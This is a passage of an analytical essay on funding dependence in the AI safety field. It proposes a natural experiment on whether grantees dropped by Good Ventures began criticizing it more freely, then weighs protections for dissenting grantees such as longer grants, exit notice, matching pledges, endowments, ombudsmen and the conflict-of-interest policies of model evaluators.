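Good Ventures' decision to stop funding several topics in June 2024 could serve as a natural experiment, because some grantees could no longer expect money from it while others still depended on it. In the earlier notation, the decision reduced *L*, the money a dropped grantee could lose by offending this donor, almost to zero. If a dropped grantee then published criticism it had believed all along, fear of losing money had probably kept it quiet. A grantee that had sincerely agreed with the funder would have had no new criticism to publish.

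A researcher would first list the leaders and senior staff of organizations affected by Good Ventures' exits, including those working on the rationality community, digital minds and wild animals. Few of these people work on AI safety in the narrow sense, but they depended on the same donor. The comparison group would be people at organizations that Good Ventures kept funding through Open Philanthropy. The researcher would then collect everything both groups posted under their own names in the year before the exits and the year after. Good Ventures told the most immediately affected grantees before it told the public, so the second period should start for each grantee when that grantee heard the news.

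Two people would code each post without seeing its date or who wrote it. They would record whether it criticized the donor, another funder or an AI company, how harshly, and whether it concerned the exits themselves. The main result would be a difference in differences, where *A* is the rate of critical posts among affected grantees and *U* the rate among unaffected ones:

effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*U* after − *U* before).

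Suppose 20 affected people together wrote 1,000 posts in each year, and the number criticizing the donor rose from 20 to 70, or from 2 to 7 per 100. If the rate among unaffected people rose from 2 to 3 per 100, the effect is 4 extra critical posts per 100.

One prolific person could account for most of that effect. If a single critic with 50 posts a year wrote 5 of the 20 earlier criticisms and 40 of the 70 later ones, the other 19 people's rate rose only from about 1.6 to 3.2 criticisms per 100 posts, and the effect without that critic would be about 0.6. Oliver Habryka is an obvious candidate, so the researcher should report the result with and without him.

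The exits may also have changed the comparison group by frightening the grantees who kept their money. If their rate fell from 2 to 1 while the dropped grantees stayed at 2, the formula would give an effect of 1 even though the dropped grantees spoke no more freely than before. A third group, such as university researchers who had never taken the donor's money, would help show which group had changed.

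Resentment is the hardest problem. People who have just lost half their budget might criticize the donor more even if they had never held anything back. Excluding posts about the exits would remove the most obvious grievances, but resentful people may also become more critical of the donor's strategy in general.

Dated drafts and private messages would be better evidence. If a grantee told a colleague in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's strategy was wrong, and published the same argument a month after losing the grant, they did not form that opinion out of resentment. The loss might still have made them care more about publishing it, which would raise *V* as *L* fell. The researcher would have to ask grantees for these documents, and those who wanted to look brave or wronged could choose which ones to share.

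The partial reversal of October 2025 covered digital minds but not wild animals, so people working in the two fields can also be compared. If those working on digital minds became more polite about the funder and those working on wild animals did not, the reason might be that the first group depended on the funder again, though the reversal could also have soothed hurt feelings. There are probably too few people for a firm result, and some may have been careful throughout because of other donors.

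Dropped grantees may criticize a funder more because they are freer to speak or because they resent being dropped. Comparing them with grantees who left on good terms, for example because another donor offered five years of support, would help to separate these explanations. Those grantees also have much less to lose, but they have no grievance. If they published 3 more critical posts per 100 after the change, compared with 4 more among the dropped grantees, most of the dropped grantees' increase would probably have come from freedom to speak, and only about one post per 100 from resentment.

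## What would protect grantees who disagree with their funders?

Funders could make criticism safer before anyone measures how much of it grantees withhold. They could reduce what a critic stands to lose, make a penalty less likely, or pay for criticism directly. To counter selection, they would also have to let different people choose the grantees.

### Longer grants and more notice

A three-year grant protects a critic for most of its term, because the funder has no renewal decision to make until near the end. Wild Animal Initiative benefited from having a multi-year grant in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding wild animal welfare but Open Philanthropy still paid the grant's two remaining years.

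If the grant is also unrestricted, the grantee can spend it on critical work without asking anyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes unrestricted grants, which Austin Chen, who has applied to it, very much appreciates. But SFF's grantees have to reapply in each round, so they have little assurance of funding the next year.

A commenter discussing Good Ventures' exits compared them to mass layoffs. People expect more notice of a mass layoff than of a single dismissal, because many workers with the same skills will be looking for jobs at once. When a dominant funder leaves a field, its former grantees have to compete for the few remaining donors. The commenter thought a funder owed its grantees patience, though not permanent support, because its earlier grants had helped make them dependent.

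Notice can make a large difference to a critic. Suppose the director with a $200,000 annual grant would need nine months to replace it, losing $150,000 in the meantime. At a 10% risk of losing the grant, the expected cost of speaking is $15,000, more than the $10,000 the director thinks the criticism is worth. If the funder had to give six months' paid notice, the loss would fall to $50,000 and the expected cost to $5,000, so the director would publish.

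Coefficient Giving's exit grants have a similar effect, but Coefficient makes them at its sole discretion, so a director who is about to attack it can't count on one. Coefficient could promise to pay exit grants whatever its reason for ending its support, except perhaps fraud. This would probably cost it little, since it often makes exit grants anyway.

A grantee can also protect itself by building reserves, which keep it open while it looks for new funding, though the money it spends from them is still a loss. But most grants leave little to save. Another commenter on the exits said that an organization typically gets about $200,000 for work that costs $200,000, while sales and marketing might make up 20% to 60% of a growing business's costs. The commenter thought it unreasonable to expect nonprofits to find new donors without funding for it.

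### Limits on one funder's share

In *EA Structural Reforms*, a list she drafted for funders with advice from Luke Kemp, Carla Zoe Cremer proposed that every EA institution cut its reliance on EA money by 50% within five years. These institutions would then have to convince outsiders that their work was good.

A strict cap could do a lot of damage. Suppose an organization gets $800,000 from Coefficient and $200,000 from everyone else. If no funder may supply more than half of its income and it finds no new donors, it can accept only $200,000 from Coefficient, and its budget falls from $1 million to $400,000. The whole field would have the same problem, because other funders would have to multiply their giving by about 2.6 to match Coefficient's, based on Manifund's figures for 2025.

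In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges, under which its donor, Jaan Tallinn, pays a set amount for every dollar a grantee raises elsewhere. Applicants who accepted these terms got a boost in the evaluation. One purpose was to make grantees more independent, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year took this form, including $1.39 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

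Matching grants encourage grantees to raise money elsewhere, whereas a funder that deducts other donors' grants from its own discourages them from doing so. The main disadvantage of matching is that organizations without rich friends or a popular cause may never collect the funder's money. It is also unclear how much of the money raised to meet the match comes from donors who would have given anyway.

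### The endowment Moskovitz considered

An endowment would protect grantees much more, because a donor who has given the money away can't withdraw it. During the 2024 discussion, a commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to a legally independent organization that would choose its own grantees. The organization could spend everything quickly and close, or pay out a minimum each year. If it funded something strange, Good Ventures could say it had no control over the decision.

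Dustin Moskovitz answered that he had once proposed this himself, but his team told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept such an excuse. The public would hold him and Cari Tuna responsible for whatever followed from their decisions, even if others made the choices in between.

Oliver Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect Good Ventures' reputation. He also disliked putting layers between a donor and a project so that nobody would associate the two, because he thought this damaged trust. But he thought an endowment would have made the field's funding more diverse, and said he had advocated one many times. Moskovitz said he was sympathetic and might return to the idea in some years "if it truly becomes impossible to achieve real plurality", but Habryka thought it was already too late.

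They were considering different benefits. An endowment would not shield the donor from blame, but it could still shield grantees from the donor. It would be expensive, though, since the new organization would need $500 million to give away $20 million a year indefinitely at a 4% payout. The donor would also presumably choose the first trustees, and grantees could come to fear them instead.

### Letting other people choose

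SFF's 2025 round shows how much the choice of evaluators can affect a grantee's recommended funding. Six Recommenders worked in the main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. The main track recommended $46,000 for MIRI and $1,245,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organization. The freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI and $26,000 for Lightcone.

An applicant who offended a few of SFF's evaluators could still get a lot of money from the rest. Of the 88 recommendations in SFF's list, 33 had money from only one track, not counting the share allocated by averaging everyone's opinions. The other tracks' Recommenders may not have disliked those projects, since a Recommender has less reason to fund something that a colleague is already funding.

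This protects applicants against a hostile evaluator but not a hostile donor, because all the money in that round came from Tallinn. Even a separate process may depend on the same donor. An earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund total of $21.29 million included $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants. Habryka had started Lightspeed partly to attract other donors, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both.

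The organizers can also override the evaluators. SFF recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth's research in 2025, then withdrew its recommendation for him in 2026 because of his public statements. Habryka, who was planning a competing process, told Chen that SFF had also adopted a rule permanently excluding anyone who did something resembling advocacy of violence, even in a joke by a fictional character. This is his paraphrase of the rule. He thought such rules had a chilling effect and that people used them for political attacks.

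Regranting, in which a donor lets individuals give away some of the donor's money, has similar limits. It helps dissenters because applicants need to convince only one person. Cremer, who posts on the EA Forum as CarlaZoeC, welcomed the FTX Future Fund's regranting, which brought interest in projects she cared about. But as far as she knew, nobody collected data on how well it worked, and the money disappeared when FTX collapsed.

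SFF's Speculation Grants are also a kind of regranting. According to Habryka, SFF blocked them for all advocacy organizations in 2026, after about 25 had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. If he is right, the people authorized to make quick grants could do so only while SFF's organizers let them.

Habryka's planned alternative, which he later announced as Lightcone Commons, would keep several evaluators but let them specialize instead of having everyone read every application. He hoped to distribute about $10 million in the first round and then run a round every quarter. Quarterly rounds would make a refusal less damaging to a critic, who could apply again in three months instead of a year. The process is too new for anyone to know whether it treats critics better.

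Cremer suggested having a random sample of EAs review the choices of one grant committee. An existing funder could adopt this check and still make its own decisions. The reviewers might notice if the committee repeatedly refused dissenters, but they would need access to confidential files and might share the committee's opinions. No AI safety funder appears to have tried this.

Existing recusal rules mostly protect against favouritism. Coefficient Giving prohibits its team members from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, and encourages those who might join a board to consider attending as observers instead. These rules don't cover the donors' own shares, or a grant investigator's grudge against an applicant. Funders could let applicants name reviewers they would rather avoid, as many academic journals let authors do. An applicant might use this to exclude the only expert who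 could spot a weak proposal, so the funder should be free to refuse the request and explain why.

Brief written reasons for refusals, which would take funders little time, would also give critics less cause to suspect a penalty.

### Promises that somebody can check

AI safety funders have often promised to tolerate criticism, and grantees value these promises. Cremer thanked one person for a public statement that she thought would help "anyone who might worry about funding". But no large funder appears to have published a grant agreement that protects criticism of the funder.

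Such a clause could briefly state that the funder will not cut, delay or refuse support because a grantee has honestly criticized the funder, its donors or a company in which they own shares. The director in the earlier example publishes if the perceived risk is below 5%, so a believable clause that lowered it from 8% to 4% would be enough. A director who put the risk at 20% would need stronger protection.

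The clause would be hard to enforce unless someone outside the grant team could read the file. An ombudsman could do this, hearing complaints in confidence and comparing the critic's application with similar ones. The funder should pay the ombudsman in advance for a fixed, non-renewable term, so that the ombudsman doesn't have the same fear of losing funding as the grantees. No large AI safety funder seems to have appointed an ombudsman for its grantees.

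An ombudsman wouldn't help people who are too nervous to complain. Cremer proposed a yearly online forum for them, where any EA could raise worries about central organizations and vote on those raised by others. Organizations would promise in advance to address the worries with the most votes. If voting were anonymous, this would be an easy remedy for pluralistic ignorance, since grantees would see how many others shared their doubts. Voting would help less with complaints that only a few people understood.

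### How evaluators protect their independence

The clearest written rules come from organizations that test AI companies' models. They deal mainly with company money, not with criticism of philanthropic funders.

METR has tightened its policy on donations from AI company employees. Beth Barnes, its founder, once wrote that it was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

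This rule is costly now that Anthropic's staff are becoming able to give away billions. Barnes had already said that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because it competes for researchers with companies whose pay was soaring. But METR has found many other supporters, including TED's Audacious Project, the Pew and Packard foundations, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A less famous organization might not find as many.

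The rule also allows some indirect ties. METR receives money through SFF, whose main donor invested in Anthropic, and from pooled funds such as Longview's, which make an employee's gift harder to trace. It also uses the companies' models for free, which it discloses.

Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, accepts payment from the companies it evaluates, but with restrictions. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges a market rate and refuses any payment that depends on the results. It takes no other grants or investments from these companies, and staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. A company that disliked the findings would still have to pay for the work, but could hire another evaluator next time.

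Epoch AI relies more on disclosure. It publishes a list of its paid work, which includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. The FrontierMath mathematicians would have learned who was paying from a list like this, if Epoch's contract with OpenAI had allowed Epoch to disclose it. Disclosure lets readers judge possible bias, but it doesn't reduce the fear of losing a client.

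An evaluator also needs the right to publish. Some companies had previously required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication.

However, the companies could still remove non-public information about themselves, or withdraw without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements, including how often it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

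This is first-hand evidence that an evaluator held back in what it said about AI companies, even though it took no money from them. METR itself listed these choices among the effects of its relationships, although leaving out weak claims is often just good editing. A stricter donation policy would not have changed these choices, because METR depends on the companies for access. A law or long-term contract guaranteeing access would be a better remedy.

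### What became of Cremer's list?

Cremer wrote her list after William MacAskill and other funders invited criticism and suggestions. She divided it into reforms she was fairly sure about, which she thought somebody should work on full-time, and others that needed more study. The list included little argument for its proposals, because she offered to write out her reasons only if funders showed that this would be worth her time.

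By her account, she met MacAskill and then emailed him more concrete steps for testing decentralized funding. She offered to advise whoever he hired to lead the work. He replied that he was busy and would forward the email to his team, but no one followed up with her. Nothing public shows how seriously his team considered her suggestions.

Some of Cremer's proposals are partly in place, but there is little sign that her list was the reason. She called the proposals standard measures against misconduct in large bureaucracies.

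| Proposal | What exists |
|---|---|
| Support for whistleblowers in EA organizations | No general scheme is apparent; SFF recommended $251,000 for OAISIS, which helps whistleblowers at AI companies |
| Funding sources on every institution's website | Some organizations do this, including METR and Epoch |
| Detailed reporting of grantmakers' conflicts | Funders have internal rules but publish few individual conflicts |
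| Half as much reliance on EA money within five years | No general commitment; SFF's matching pledges encourage outside fundraising |
| Collective funding decisions | SFF uses several Recommenders, but the donor decides last |
| Yearly forum of concerns with promised replies | No equivalent is apparent |
| A permanent source of outside criticism | Only occasional contests and individual grants |

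Her most ambitious idea was a "counter foundation", which would pay for investigative journalism and critical research on EA and other philanthropic institutions. Independent people would run it, and its minimum budget would be tied to what EA funders spent elsewhere. A minimum of 0.5% of the $566 million that AI safety received in 2025 would be about $2.8 million a year, enough to pay 14 people $200,000 each.

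A counter-foundation would pay people for criticism that mostly benefits others, which promises can't do. Its staff wouldn't depend on the funders they criticized, as long as those funders couldn't change the minimum. But the staff would know less than the grantees about what happens inside a program, and would still need frightened people to talk to them. They would also have a reason to keep finding faults, since that would be their job.

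### More donors, same advisers

Most of these measures would matter less if grantees had many independent donors. Anthropic's employees could be such donors, but Chen had the impression that they planned to give mostly through Longview Philanthropy. Habryka expected advisers to block many of the employees' grants because they seemed too weird or would anger another funder.

He was speculating about people he hoped to compete with, but the arithmetic supports part of his worry. If a research group can approach ten new donors and each independently has a 20% chance of funding it, the group has an 89% chance of getting funded by at least one. If all ten rely on a single adviser who has a 20% chance of recommending the group, its chance of getting funded is at most 20%, however rich the donors are.

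Habryka made a similar argument about Open Philanthropy in 2024. He thought that a new donor giving more than about $200 million should hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff into a separate organization, because those who stayed would keep worrying about Good Ventures' reputation. Moskovitz preferred Open Philanthropy to have several donors, hoping this would make it less dependent on him. Someone else pointed out that think tanks have started with one funder and gradually earned a separate reputation by working with others.

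The Survival and Flourishing Fund now publishes extra recommendations for donors who want to fund projects beyond what Tallinn pays for, such as those in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). These donors can replace Tallinn's money if he withdraws, but they won't do much for an applicant whom the Recommenders rejected.

Donors who work at AI companies present a separate problem. A grantee with one grant from Good Ventures and another from Anthropic employees has less to fear from criticizing Good Ventures, and possibly more to fear from criticizing Anthropic. Having both funders would still be safer than having only one, as long as the grantee could survive losing either.

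### Would donors give less?

Donors may object that they will give less if they have less control. Moskovitz, for one, wanted "agency over our grants".

Suppose a donor would give $100 million a year with full control and $80 million without it. Giving up control would be worthwhile only if the $80 million did at least 25% more good per dollar, through better criticism or better choices, which is a lot to expect. If the donor instead promised only six months' notice and gave 1% less as a result, the remaining money would have to do only about 1% more good per dollar.

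Funders therefore have good reason to start with the protections that are easiest to adopt, such as notice, written reasons and a clause about criticism. None of these requires a donor to support work they dislike. Endowments and collective decisions would protect dissenters better, but they are also the most likely to drive donors away.

Habryka's process is meant to reassure donors by letting them decide last, after they have seen what the evaluators think and what another million dollars would buy. That may suit Moskovitz, who has backed Lightcone Commons, but a donor could still veto funding for a critic they personally disliked.
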